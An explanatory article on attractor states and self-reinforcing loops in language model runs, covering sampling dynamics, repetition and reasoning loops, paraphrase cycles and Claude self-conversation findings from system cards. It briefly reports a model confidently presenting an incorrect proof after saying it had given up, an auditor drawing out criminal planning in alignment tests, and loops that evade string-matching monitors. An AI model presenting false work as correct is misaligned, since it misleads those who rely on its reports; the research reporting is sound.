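# Attractor states and self-reinforcing loops in long language model runs

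## What an attractor is in a language model run

A large language model takes in a passage of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. The software around it picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Because each output becomes part of the next input, a pattern in the text can reinforce itself over a long run. The run may settle into repeating one sentence, exchanging ritual farewells that neither speaker ends, playing a character nobody asked for, or retrying the same failed command. Researchers call these patterns attractors, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) describe it as two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 moving from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless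 symbols as they talk to each other.

Companies run many copies of one model at once. The copies share the same weights, the numbers fixed in training, but each copy sees its own inputs. If a harmful pattern is an attractor, the shared weights may or may not lead every copy into it, depending on which of several meanings of "attractor" is used.

### From one token to a long run

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. A model's context is the text it reads before producing the next token. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the context, and the process repeats. The weights don't change during the run, so each step affects the next only through the text.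 The maximum length of the context is called the context window. Once the window is full, in the simplest scheme, the oldest token is dropped whenever a new one is added.

A run is one continuous use of a model, from its first input to its last output. Most runs need a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and feeds its outputs back to it. In a chat, the harness places each reply in a transcript, adds the person's next message and calls the model again. In an agent run, the model writes a command, and the harness executes it and adds the result, such as an error message, to the context for the next call.

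*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) separates the model from the harness's rule for what text to keep, and compares three such rules. An "append" loop adds each output to everything before it. A "replace" loop keeps only the latest output, as when an agent works from a summary that it keeps rewriting. A "dialog" loop also appends, but labels each turn with its speaker. The same model can behave differently under two of these rules simply because it is reading different text by step ten.

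### Temperature and entropy

Sampling temperature controls how much the choice of each token can vary by changing the model's probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model has only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and gives them probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent after some context. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, so at T = 0.5 the probability of "yes" rises to about 91 percent. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and at T = 2 "yes" falls to about 52 percent.

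Output entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is 0 bits when one token is certain and 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely.

| Temperature | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.7% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 52.3% | 27.9% | 19.8% | 1.47 |

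The context also changes the entropy. If the last ten tokens were all "yes", the model might now give "yes" a probability of 99 percent and split the rest evenly, which lowers the entropy at temperature 1 to 0.09 bits. At temperature 2, "yes" would still have a probability of 88 percent. A run that has built up enough of a pattern in its context can therefore continue that pattern at temperatures that would have produced varied output at the start.

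### Attractors, basins and cycles

A pocket calculator can show the original idea of an attractor. If you set it to radians, enter any number and press the cosine key repeatedly, the display approaches 0.739 and stays there. That number is a fixed point, because its cosine is itself, and an attractor, because other starting numbers lead to it. The set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its basin, which here is every real number. If you press the 1/x key instead, starting from 4, the display alternates between 4 and 0.25 forever, a cycle with a period of two. Starting from 5 gives a different cycle, and no cycle attracts starting numbers from outside it, so a system can repeat forever without having an attractor.

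In a language model, an attractor is a pattern of behavior that runs from different starting points move towards and then tend to stay in. Its basin is the set of starting points from which runs reach it. A fixed point would be a sentence that comes back unchanged when the model rewrites it, and a cycle would be two or more outputs that repeat in turn. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) sorts loops into contractive ones, which settle in one region of meaning; oscillatory ones, which move among a few regions; and exploratory ones, which never settle. Tacheny's experiments produced no oscillation, but *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model told to paraphrase its own paraphrases ends up repeating them with a fixed period.

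### Why the term is an analogy

Unlike a calculator's cosine key, a language model at ordinary temperatures does not give the same answer every time. Kaplanski's main setting was a 30-step append loop using OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of outputs about 35 percent of the time, solely because of random sampling.

The state of a run is also hard to define. A growing transcript can never return to an earlier state because it keeps getting longer, and a transcript that drops its oldest text no longer contains its full history. Only the output, or its general meaning, repeats. To detect this repetition, researchers convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for clusters. The number of "states" they find depends on how finely they divide the outputs. Tacheny points out that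 the classical stability theorems assume properties, such as smoothness, that no one can check for a model rewriting text. Kaplanski also explicitly does not claim to prove that the model has attractors in a deeper, internal sense.

Exact mathematics does apply in one respect, but it is less helpful than it looks. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, treat every possible context as a state and every new token as a jump between states. They prove that a model with a fixed window has a single stationary distribution, which means that if it runs for long enough, the share of time it spends in each context is the same whatever the prompt was. This distribution is spread over all possible texts, and a run that follows it will eventually leave any pattern it enters, which is close to the opposite of all copies sharing one attractor.

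A model can take a very long time to reach its long-run distribution. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. It reached that distribution in 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.2 it had not reached it after a million. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, they put the number of possible one-token jumps at about 10^9632, so no real run gets anywhere near the long run that the theorem describes. The states that people observe and call attractors are places where runs linger on the way there.

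*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states the theorem's condition for simpler models that use only the last few tokens: every context must be reachable from every other, and the moves between contexts must not be periodic. Sampling from the full range of tokens meets this condition because every token has a nonzero probability. Always choosing the most probable token breaks it because each context then determines the next. Since there are finitely many contexts, a run that never stops must eventually return to one it has already visited and repeat from there. In this case, the model has strictly inescapable cycles, possibly many, with different prompts leading to different ones.

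### Arrival, staying and return

For ordinary runs the useful question is how much of the dynamical-systems meaning survives, and three tests settle most of it.

- **Arrival.** Runs from different starts reach the same behavior. The starts have to differ in ways that could matter, such as topic, wording or assigned role.
- **Staying.** Runs that reach the behavior keep it up when they continue, for much longer than chance would explain.
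- **Return.** If someone disturbs a settled run, for example by inserting unrelated text, it comes back to the behavior.

If many runs end in the same behavior, that behavior passes only the arrival test, because the runs might have left it had they continued. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and found that the final turns fell into a region characteristic of each model. They were careful to call these regions "attractor-like", by analogy. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in comparable regions. These results are good evidence of arrival, but the main experiments did not disturb a settled debate to see whether it would recover.

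Tacheny defines an attractor as the center of a stretch of consecutive outputs that resemble one another, so any run whose outputs stay similar for a while has one. In the experiment, a small model (deepseek-r1:8b) rewrote one sentence about music 50 times to make it more fluent. At a middling similarity threshold, the outputs formed two clusters, one covering steps 0 to 18 and the other steps 21 to 50. A stricter threshold gave five clusters, and a looser one gave a single cluster. The run did stay in one cluster for about thirty steps, but with only one starting sentence, the experiment cannot show whether different starting points lead to the same cluster. It also did not test whether the run would return to a cluster after being disturbed.

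The return test is the rarest, and it is where Kaplanski contributes most. In that study, a loop runs for a while, the experimenter inserts text, and the loop continues to step 30. The insertions ranged from 5 to 400 tokens in loops with a shortened context and up to 3,000 in loops that kept their whole history. Off-topic text changed the final cluster in 22 to 26 percent of runs, no more than random sampling does by itself, while 200 tokens taken from another run of the same loop changed it in 54 percent. But a different final cluster does not show a lasting escape. With the context cut to its latest 12,000 characters, only about 36 percent of runs given 400 tokens left their cluster at the insertion and were still outside it at the end. When the harness kept the whole history, that share passed 50 percent at around 400 tokens and reached 75 to 80 percent at 1,500.

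The model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the memory rule. Under the cut-off, the inserted text dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, so the apparently strong pull back may partly be due to the loss of that text. Kaplanski notes that a harness that drops attacks from the context will also drop corrections, which makes it harder to correct a drifted run with one message. These results are for small OpenAI models and for clusters of meaning, and the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems. The dependence on memory probably will, because the memory rule determines what the model reads. Anyone who claims that a behavior is stable should therefore specify the harness.

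### Self-reinforcement without a common endpoint

Separate runs can also settle firmly into different states. The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each ball drawn at random goes back with another ball of its color, so each draw makes its color more likely on the next. If the first ball is red, the chance of red rises from one half to two thirds, and after three reds in a row it is four fifths. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) makes the link to text explicit, since an urn of this kind also works as a generator that writes its next symbol according to how often it has written each symbol before.

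The share of red in every such urn eventually settles, because each draw changes it less as the urn fills. One draw moves the share a long way when the urn holds two balls, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point when it holds a thousand. The final share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). Two urns with identical contents and rules therefore have only about a one in ten chance of settling within five percentage points of each other, and the average gap between them is about 33 points. The expected share after the next draw always equals the present share, so nothing pulls the urn back from where chance took it in the early draws. Economists call this lock-in.

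Suppose reinforcement is stronger, so that the chance of drawing a color grows with the square of its number of balls. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes a result showing that, from some point on, every draw is the same color. That color is still equally likely to be red or blue.

A small change in the rule does produce a common endpoint. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds balls of the drawn color and also some of the other color, so red's share tends to move back towards one half. Every urn ends at one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn color and only one of the other. Pemantle and Volkov, in *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z has finite range*, distinguish urns by whether they have a drift. The limit is random if there is no drift. If there is a drift towards one point, every urn goes there, and only this kind of urn has an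 attractor in the sense that would make copies alike.

But the two can be hard to tell apart over a limited time. In the urn that adds 1,000 and 1, the first million draws close on average less than 3 percent of the gap that the first draw opened, so the urn looks locked in. A language model run is also short, and it may end before a weak pull towards a common behavior becomes visible.

Copies of a model can also resemble each other because they started alike. If many Pólya urns each start with 90 red balls and 10 blue, nearly all of them settle within a few points of 90 percent red, although nothing attracts them to that share. Shared weights and a shared system prompt can have the same effect on copies. The arrival test distinguishes a shared start from an attractor by varying the start. An urn that starts with 10 red balls and 90 blue settles near 10 percent red under Pólya's rule but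 still approaches one half under Friedman's. The correlation between copies is separate from how firmly any one of them gets stuck, so for a group of copies it matters whether a harmful pattern draws in runs from many different inputs or each run only reinforces whatever came first.

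## Repetition within one output and in repeated rewriting

The simplest self-reinforcing loop in a language model is the repetition of a sentence. Suppose the context contains "I love oranges." followed by "I love". The word "oranges" was already a plausible continuation, and the context now also contains an example of it following "I love". Attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one, lets the model copy whatever followed the same words before. If the model writes "oranges" again, the context contains two examples, and a third becomes more likely still.

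Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect by training a model of 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, giving it one sentence copied 100 times in a row, and recording the probability the model assigned to each token of each copy. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. For each copy they calculated the average token probability, the share of tokens that had become more probable than in the first copy, and a "winner rate", the share of tokens that had become more probable and were also the model's top choice. Software that always takes the top choice would reproduce those winning tokens.

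A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of tokens, even in the random strings. All three measures then rose almost continuously until they leveled off. They rose faster for sentences that the model initially assigned a high probability.

The effect is larger on a whole sentence than on one token. The invented figures below are for a sentence of five equally probable tokens.

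| Copies already in the context | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 60% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% |

Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always takes the most probable token. Here it would start looping after one copy, because a token at 60 percent is already the most probable. Random sampling at temperature 1 would still have a 92 percent chance of breaking off at that point. After ten copies, sampling would produce about 19 more on average before breaking off, assuming the probability stayed at 99 percent.

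Because the experimenters wrote the repetitions themselves, their results are evidence about whether a model keeps repeating a sentence, not about how the repetition starts. The results with random strings also show that almost any sentence can reinforce itself, so two runs can get stuck on different sentences, much as two Pólya urns can settle at different proportions of red balls. The effect was stronger for likely sentences, which probably makes runs more prone to repeating stock phrases, but the experiment did not test whether different prompts lead to the same phrase.

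### Where the tendency comes from

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned copying as a shortcut. Copying is often correct, since names and technical terms have to recur throughout an article. But only about 0.02 percent of sentences in their Wikipedia data repeat the one before, so the model had very few verbatim loops to imitate.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace the problem to the ordinary repetition of phrases in human writing. They measured the share of two-word sequences in a text that are repeats. "The army and the army" scores 25 percent because one of its four sequences is a repeat. They sorted each of five text collections by this score, divided it into six parts with equal word counts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model (an OpenAI design from 2019) on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text,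 and they amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold.

Sorting by repetition may also sort by subject or style, so this correlation does not establish the cause. Li and colleagues therefore tested an intervention called repetition dropout. During training, they randomly blocked the model's attention to phrases that occur more than once in a passage, so it had to predict the following words without them. The trained models repeated themselves much less, even with the block removed. This is good evidence that models learn the copying shortcut from harmless repetition in their training data and then overuse it.

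Greedy decoding contributes to repetition by favoring likely sentences, which reinforce themselves most, and then choosing the repeat whenever it ranks first. But it can't be the whole cause, because Xu and colleagues saw the probability of repeated sentences rise in text that no decoding method had produced.

Increasing model size alone did not eliminate repetition in the models of that period. Li and colleagues found that repetition under greedy decoding in the OPT family fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters but little beyond that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily. Training on instructions and answers helped only if the new text had little repetition. In the output of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 48 percent of two-word sequences were repeats. That rate fell to 15 percent after training on the Alpaca instruction set, which had a rate of 5.5 percent,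 but rose to 54 percent after training on instructions built from Wikipedia, which had a rate of 10.3 percent.

### Loops in reasoning models

By the mid-2020s, verbatim loops had become rare in many chat models. They returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. A chain of thought often restates facts, backtracks and restarts, and each of these steps can return the model to an earlier point in its reasoning.

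Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a string of 30 consecutive tokens) at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at temperature 0, and smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. The two families below consist mostly of "students", models that learned from the written reasoning of a stronger "teacher".

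| Share of answers that loop at temperature 0 | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 students built on Qwen | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 students and their teacher, QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

Looping fell as the temperature rose from 0 to 1 and largely disappeared at the upper end. The rates depend on the definition of looping. If ten appearances of a 10-gram count as looping, QwQ-32B's rate rises from 4 to 49 percent, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model needed several times.

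Models also looped more on harder problems. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 51 percent of its answers to hard problems and 13 percent of its answers to easy ones. The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which looped more on easy problems because it often got stuck after finding the answer, repeating that it would now present it.

A student that perfectly learned its teacher's behavior would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. They built a small puzzle to show how such errors can produce a loop. A walker must go from a start point, through a hub, to a target at the end of one of five paths. In the training examples, the walker moves towards the target 70 percent of the time and goes back to the start 30 percent of the time. A perfect learner using greedy decoding would walk straight to the target.

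If the model cannot tell which of the five paths is correct, it spreads the 70 percent evenly and each path gets 14 percent, while going back to the start keeps its 30 percent. Greedy decoding then goes back every time. In general, if the easy step has probability p and the model cannot distinguish the correct step among n candidates, each candidate gets (1 − p)/n, and greedy decoding chooses the easy step whenever p is larger than (1 − p)/n. A transformer (the standard design for language models) with 85 million parameters behaved much like this after training on the puzzle. It moved back and forth between start and hub and reached the target in only 5.5 percent of attempts, compared with the 20 percent expected from choosing a path at random. When the researchers shortened the paths, the model learned to find the right one and the loops disappeared.

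In a second version of the puzzle, the walker picks a path at random, returns to the start if it is a dead end, and tries again. The model's probabilities for the five paths were slightly uneven, and the same path ranked first on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the hub. Under greedy decoding, the model took its most-used path about 12 times on average and found the target in only 44 percent of attempts. Some of this repetition comes from a lasting bias in how the model processes the puzzle, regardless of its earlier choices. The evidence is that the second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60 percent of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked path. Self-reinforcement could also contribute, since every choice goes into the context.

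Self-reinforcement still makes a loop harder to leave. In real chains of thought, the model's probabilities look normal when a loop begins, and the model grows more confident with each repeat. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first puzzle by making one in every thousand training examples an endless loop. The probability of going back to the start then rose towards 100 percent as a loop continued, but it stayed roughly flat without those examples. A few documents full of repeated text may therefore be enough to teach a large model to continue any loop it enters. The puzzle figures here come from models retrained after the researchers corrected an error in their training code. That error did not affect the tests on the open reasoning models.

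The researchers used one of the real answers to compare student and teacher directly. The student, the smallest OpenThinker3 model, was working on a problem about sorting letters into pairs when it began to repeat "the word is the pair sorted" endlessly. The researchers cut the text just before this final loop and had both models continue it with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. When the models continued the text at temperature 0.7, an AI judge found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and 1 of the student's 50.

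This is a single example, but it suggests that the loop depends on the combination of text and weights. If so, another copy of the same model will probably keep looping when given the stuck transcript, while a stronger model might not. These were small open models from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about today's largest systems. Pipis and colleagues suspect that every model has some problems hard enough to make it loop, but they did not test this.

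### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much larger model released only to selected partners, describes a rarer loop called "answer thrashing" in transcripts from the model's training. The model tries to write one word or number but produces another. It notes the mistake, then makes it again, often expressing anger or distress. It usually recovers and gives the correct answer, but occasionally it returns an empty answer, such as a blank list.

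Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01 percent of training transcripts, around 70 percent less often than in the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and does not expect to see it at an appreciable rate in real use. Anthropic previously attributed thrashing to training on problems whose wrong answers were marked as correct. But thrashing also occurs on variable names in code, for example, so Anthropic now suspects a more general cause, which is that the model has memorized some sequences so firmly that it produces them even when the surrounding text calls for something else.

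For copies of the same model, the suspected cause of thrashing matters more than its low rate. A memorized sequence is stored in the weights that every copy shares, so a task that sets off thrashing in one copy could plausibly do so in others. Anthropic does not report running the same task many times to test this. However, the model usually recovers, which suggests that this is a weak trap.

The system card also describes longer loops of reasoning, which often accompany repeated failure. The model was asked to prove an inequality that could not be proved. It wrote that it was giving up but kept trying, then switched to a trivial special case, went over that approach 56 times, and confidently presented an incorrect proof. Its wording could change between attempts while the approach stayed the same, as also happens when a model rewrites whole texts.

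### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, eight models paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous round's output. The outputs soon alternated between two forms. For instance, a sentence about the American filibuster switched between starting with "In this way" and "In this manner", with matching changes later in the sentence.

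The study scores this pattern by comparing each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier. The edit distance between them is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is 1 minus the average distance, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, but the study also compared all 15 rounds with one another and found that the even rounds resembled each other, as did the odd rounds. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. An ordinary paraphrase has a distance of about 0.68 from its source, which is equivalent to a score of 0.32.

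The study's explanation for this cycle is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Copying from a growing context cannot explain the cycle, because the model sees only the latest version. Over successive rounds, the models became more confident in each new version, and the previous version became easier to predict from the new one. Other reversible tasks gave similar results, with scores of 0.87 for translating back and forth and 0.86 for polishing a text. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle grew from two steps to three. The pattern depended on what the harness kept, as it did in Kaplanski's loops.

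The alternation persisted when the researchers tried to break it by switching at random among four prompts or by rotating among four models from three companies. It also persisted when they altered 5 percent of the text after every round. The score was 0.77 without these edits, and it fell only to 0.73 with synonym replacement, 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and 0.62 with word swaps.

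In each round, the model produced ten candidates and the harness kept the most probable one, which made the text more likely to settle into a cycle. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning, so an ordinary harness that uses whatever the model samples may produce a weaker cycle than the one in the main results.

These results are strong evidence that repeated rewriting leads texts to a common form, but not to common content. Nearly every text ends up alternating between two versions, but those versions keep the subject of the original, so a sentence about the filibuster alternates between two sentences about the filibuster. If many copies of the model rewrote different documents, each document would tend to alternate between its own two versions, and the copies would not converge on one message. If they all started from the same document, they could well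 end up with similar pairs of texts, although the study did not measure how closely repeated runs agree.

### When the instruction prevents settling

Some instructions keep a text changing as it is repeatedly rewritten. Tacheny also ran the music-sentence loop with a second prompt, keeping the model, starting sentence and temperature (0.8) the same. The fluency prompt required the meaning to stay exactly the same. Under the second prompt, the model had to summarize the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way".

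Consecutive outputs of the fluency loop had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 means identical meaning, and similarity to the original text settled at about 0.75. In the negation loop, consecutive outputs mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and no clusters formed in 50 steps. Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls whether a loop settles.

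That claim is too strong for an experiment with one model, one starting sentence and apparently one trajectory per prompt. The instructions also partly determine the result, since one prompt is an instruction to keep the meaning the same and the other is an instruction to change it. The test for clusters requires consecutive outputs to be similar, so it would find no clusters in a loop that alternated between two opposite claims. Comparing outputs two steps apart, as the paraphrase study did, would have detected such a loop.

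The narrower finding, that the same weights can settle under one instruction and wander under another, is convincing and fits the idea of reversible tasks. Plain negation is reversible because negating a sentence twice restores the original claim. A summary discards details that no later step can restore, so the loop cannot easily return to an earlier text. The finding also makes it harder to generalize about a model's attractors, since a behavior that runs settle into during one task may not attract them in another. Ko and Geiping note that both rewriting studies involve a single agent with a single task, which is more constrained than an open conversation.

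### What penalties and temperature can fix

Software can discourage repetition while the model is writing. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A stricter method, n-gram blocking, forbids any sequence of a chosen length from appearing twice.

A mild penalty does little against a well-established loop. A token with a probability of 99 percent has odds of 99 to 1, and halving those odds only lowers the probability to 98 percent. Halving the odds once for every earlier use would bring the probability below 50 percent after seven uses, but the same rule would also penalize "the" and the main character's name. Xu and colleagues criticize blocking for similarly suppressing necessary repetition along with the useless kind.

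They instead propose a training method, DITTO, which shows the model artificial texts made of one repeated sentence and trains it to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. They report much less repetition, with no loss in the model's ability to predict normal text. Similarly, in Pipis and colleagues' second puzzle, when the training examples slightly favored paths that the walker had not yet tried, looping under greedy decoding disappeared and the model always reached the target.

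Higher temperature shortens a loop. If each token in the same five-token sentence has a 99 percent probability at temperature 1, and two alternatives split the remaining 1 percent equally, the loop would continue for about 19 more copies on average. At temperature 0.5 it would continue for about 3,900, and at temperature 2 for about one.

Raising the temperature frees the run without teaching the model anything. In a version of the first puzzle whose training examples included some wrong turns, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the target only 72 percent of the time. In the second puzzle, where the errors were small, temperature was enough. The model's walks were about as short as those in its training examples, and it succeeded about 99 percent of the time. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap when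 the errors in learning are large.

Neither a higher temperature nor a repetition penalty reliably stops a model from repeating the same content in new words. Higher temperatures made successive paraphrases differ more, but the paraphrases kept alternating until the text turned into nonsense. The closest evidence on penalties is the synonym test, which, like a penalty, forces some of the words to change. It barely weakened the cycle.

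The same can happen in a chain of thought. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the smallest OpenThinker3 model made a mistake, ran into a contradiction and started again. It repeated the same faulty argument about five more times and left the loop only by making a different mistake. A penalty on repeated words could have changed the phrasing of each attempt without correcting the arithmetic. A monitor that searches for repeated strings could also miss a loop like this, because the wording can change each time.

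## What two copies of one model end up saying to each other

In a self-conversation, two copies of the same model take turns, and the harness passes each copy's reply to the other as though a person had written it. Most of these experiments set no task, whereas a model that rewrites its own text has an instruction to follow. Developers train chat models to respond to requests, so when there is none, a slight leaning towards some topic or tone can build up from reply to reply.

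### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The best-known case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the tests it ran before releasing the model. As part of a study of the model's possible welfare, researchers connected two copies and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom" to see what they did when no human user was involved.

In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies quickly started discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. The tone was always warm and enthusiastic. The copies then thanked each other profusely, and their language became more poetic and spiritual. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or a collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. The copies drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned supernatural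 beings.

In a transcript that Anthropic calls representative, the copies start by asking how each of them handles uncertainty. Halfway through, one says they have gone "from uncertainty to cosmic participation". By the end they are exchanging "Namaste", then a praying-hands emoji, then bracketed stage directions for silence. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage.

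The figure of 90 to 100 percent applies only to the first stage, the talk about consciousness. Anthropic writes only that "most" conversations reached the last stage. In its word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns, "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The more obvious religious symbols were less common than this shared vocabulary, with the praying-hands emoji in 42.5 percent of transcripts and the Om symbol in 32 percent.

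The averages can also mislead. A spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per transcript, or about 3,000 times in all, but 2,725 of those uses were in a single conversation. The other 199 conversations averaged between one and two uses each. Transcripts that consist of little but spirals do exist, but they aren't typical.

### Bliss during an assigned task

The open-ended prompts all make effectively the same request, so reaching the same ending from them is only weak evidence of an attractor. Anthropic's automated alignment tests had more varied starting points, with Claude Opus 4 given a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The model still reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of conversations. Anthropic had not seen any comparable state.

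In one example, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behavior, and Claude Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and a scheme for hiding cryptocurrency payments. By the middle of the conversation, it was praising the "profound beauty" of understanding the system it was part of. It ended with the Japanese characters for "one", "nothingness" and "emptiness", followed by lines in the style of Zen verse.

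These conversations show that a run can reach the bliss state without an open invitation to chat, even when it starts with a criminal plan. But only 13 percent did so, compared with "most" of the open-ended conversations, even though they had 20 more turns, so an assigned task seems to keep many runs away from the state. It is also unclear how much the other speaker contributed. In a separate test for the same card, a model based on Claude played the users. If a Claude model also played the other speaker in the alignment tests, these were partly self-conversations, and the figure may overstate how often Claude Opus 4 would drift into bliss with a person.

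Data from real users suggest that the behavior was rare in ordinary use. Anthropic screened 250,000 transcripts from early testing of an intermediate version of the model and found signs of extreme happiness in 1,787 of them. Joyful philosophical exchanges about consciousness formed a cluster that made up 3.87 percent of those, or about 70 conversations. That is about 3 in every 10,000 of the transcripts screened. Because Anthropic screened for expressions of joy, it could have missed other conversations that drifted in the same direction, and those it found may not have gone as far as symbols and silence.

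### What later Claude models did instead

For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic returned to the experiment with a series of models. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with another copy of itself, starting from different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Results for three of the models show how much the pattern changed.

| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
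|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, talked mostly about the conversation itself. The bliss ending, which Anthropic describes here as long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, did not occur in the 4.5 generation or later. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 37.

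*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of these results, reports that consciousness was the main topic in about 35 percent of Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself. This is lower than the 90 to 100 percent in the 2025 card because the two figures count different things. Two copies can discuss consciousness early in a conversation that is mostly about something else.

The subject also changed less than the table suggests. Claude Mythos Preview most often opened by asking the other copy what its experience was like and requesting an unrehearsed answer. Claude Opus 4 used to start with a similar question, though the newer model kept discussing the uncertainty instead of moving on to cosmic unity.

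In one conversation, two copies discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine or performed, then wrote a sonnet together about a function that calls itself. They then tried to stop. They exchanged handshake emoji, and one copy promised that if another symbol came, it would let that be the last word. The other thanked it and said it would treat that message as the last word, but a turtle emoji from their sonnet followed.

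Anthropic observed a similar lack of direction across the models. Some pairs invented a small task at the start, but it faded within a few turns, and they then either tried to end the exchange or drifted into repetitive loops. The models may therefore all have difficulty finishing a conversation that has no purpose, with each model's training determining what it does instead. A chatbot normally has to answer every message it receives, so two of them can keep a conversation going by exchanging goodbyes.

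At a rate of 55 percent, two separate conversations between copies of Claude Mythos Preview would both end in circular talk about ending only about 30 percent of the time (0.55 × 0.55), assuming the runs are independent. The table of contents of Anthropic's June 2026 card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists no section on self-conversations, so the series does not directly continue there.

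The Mythos Preview card also describes a test in which the other speaker contributed almost nothing, typing only "hi" again and again. In informal trials, Claude Opus 4 responded with fun facts about each successive number, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced musical parodies. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on a larger scale, and it often wrote serial stories over dozens of turns, each story different, with casts of ducks, crows and talking cows. Claude Opus 4 did not drift into bliss in this test, which suggests that the second copy's enthusiasm contributed to the drift when two copies talked, but a few informal trials cannot settle that.

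### Models from other companies

In February 2026, a researcher in MATS, an AI safety training program, published a catalogue covering many more companies' models. The researcher gave both copies the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five opening prompts, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?", and let them talk for 30 turns. For most of the large commercial models, the conversations ended in roughly the same way under all five opening prompts, but the endings differed greatly from model to model.

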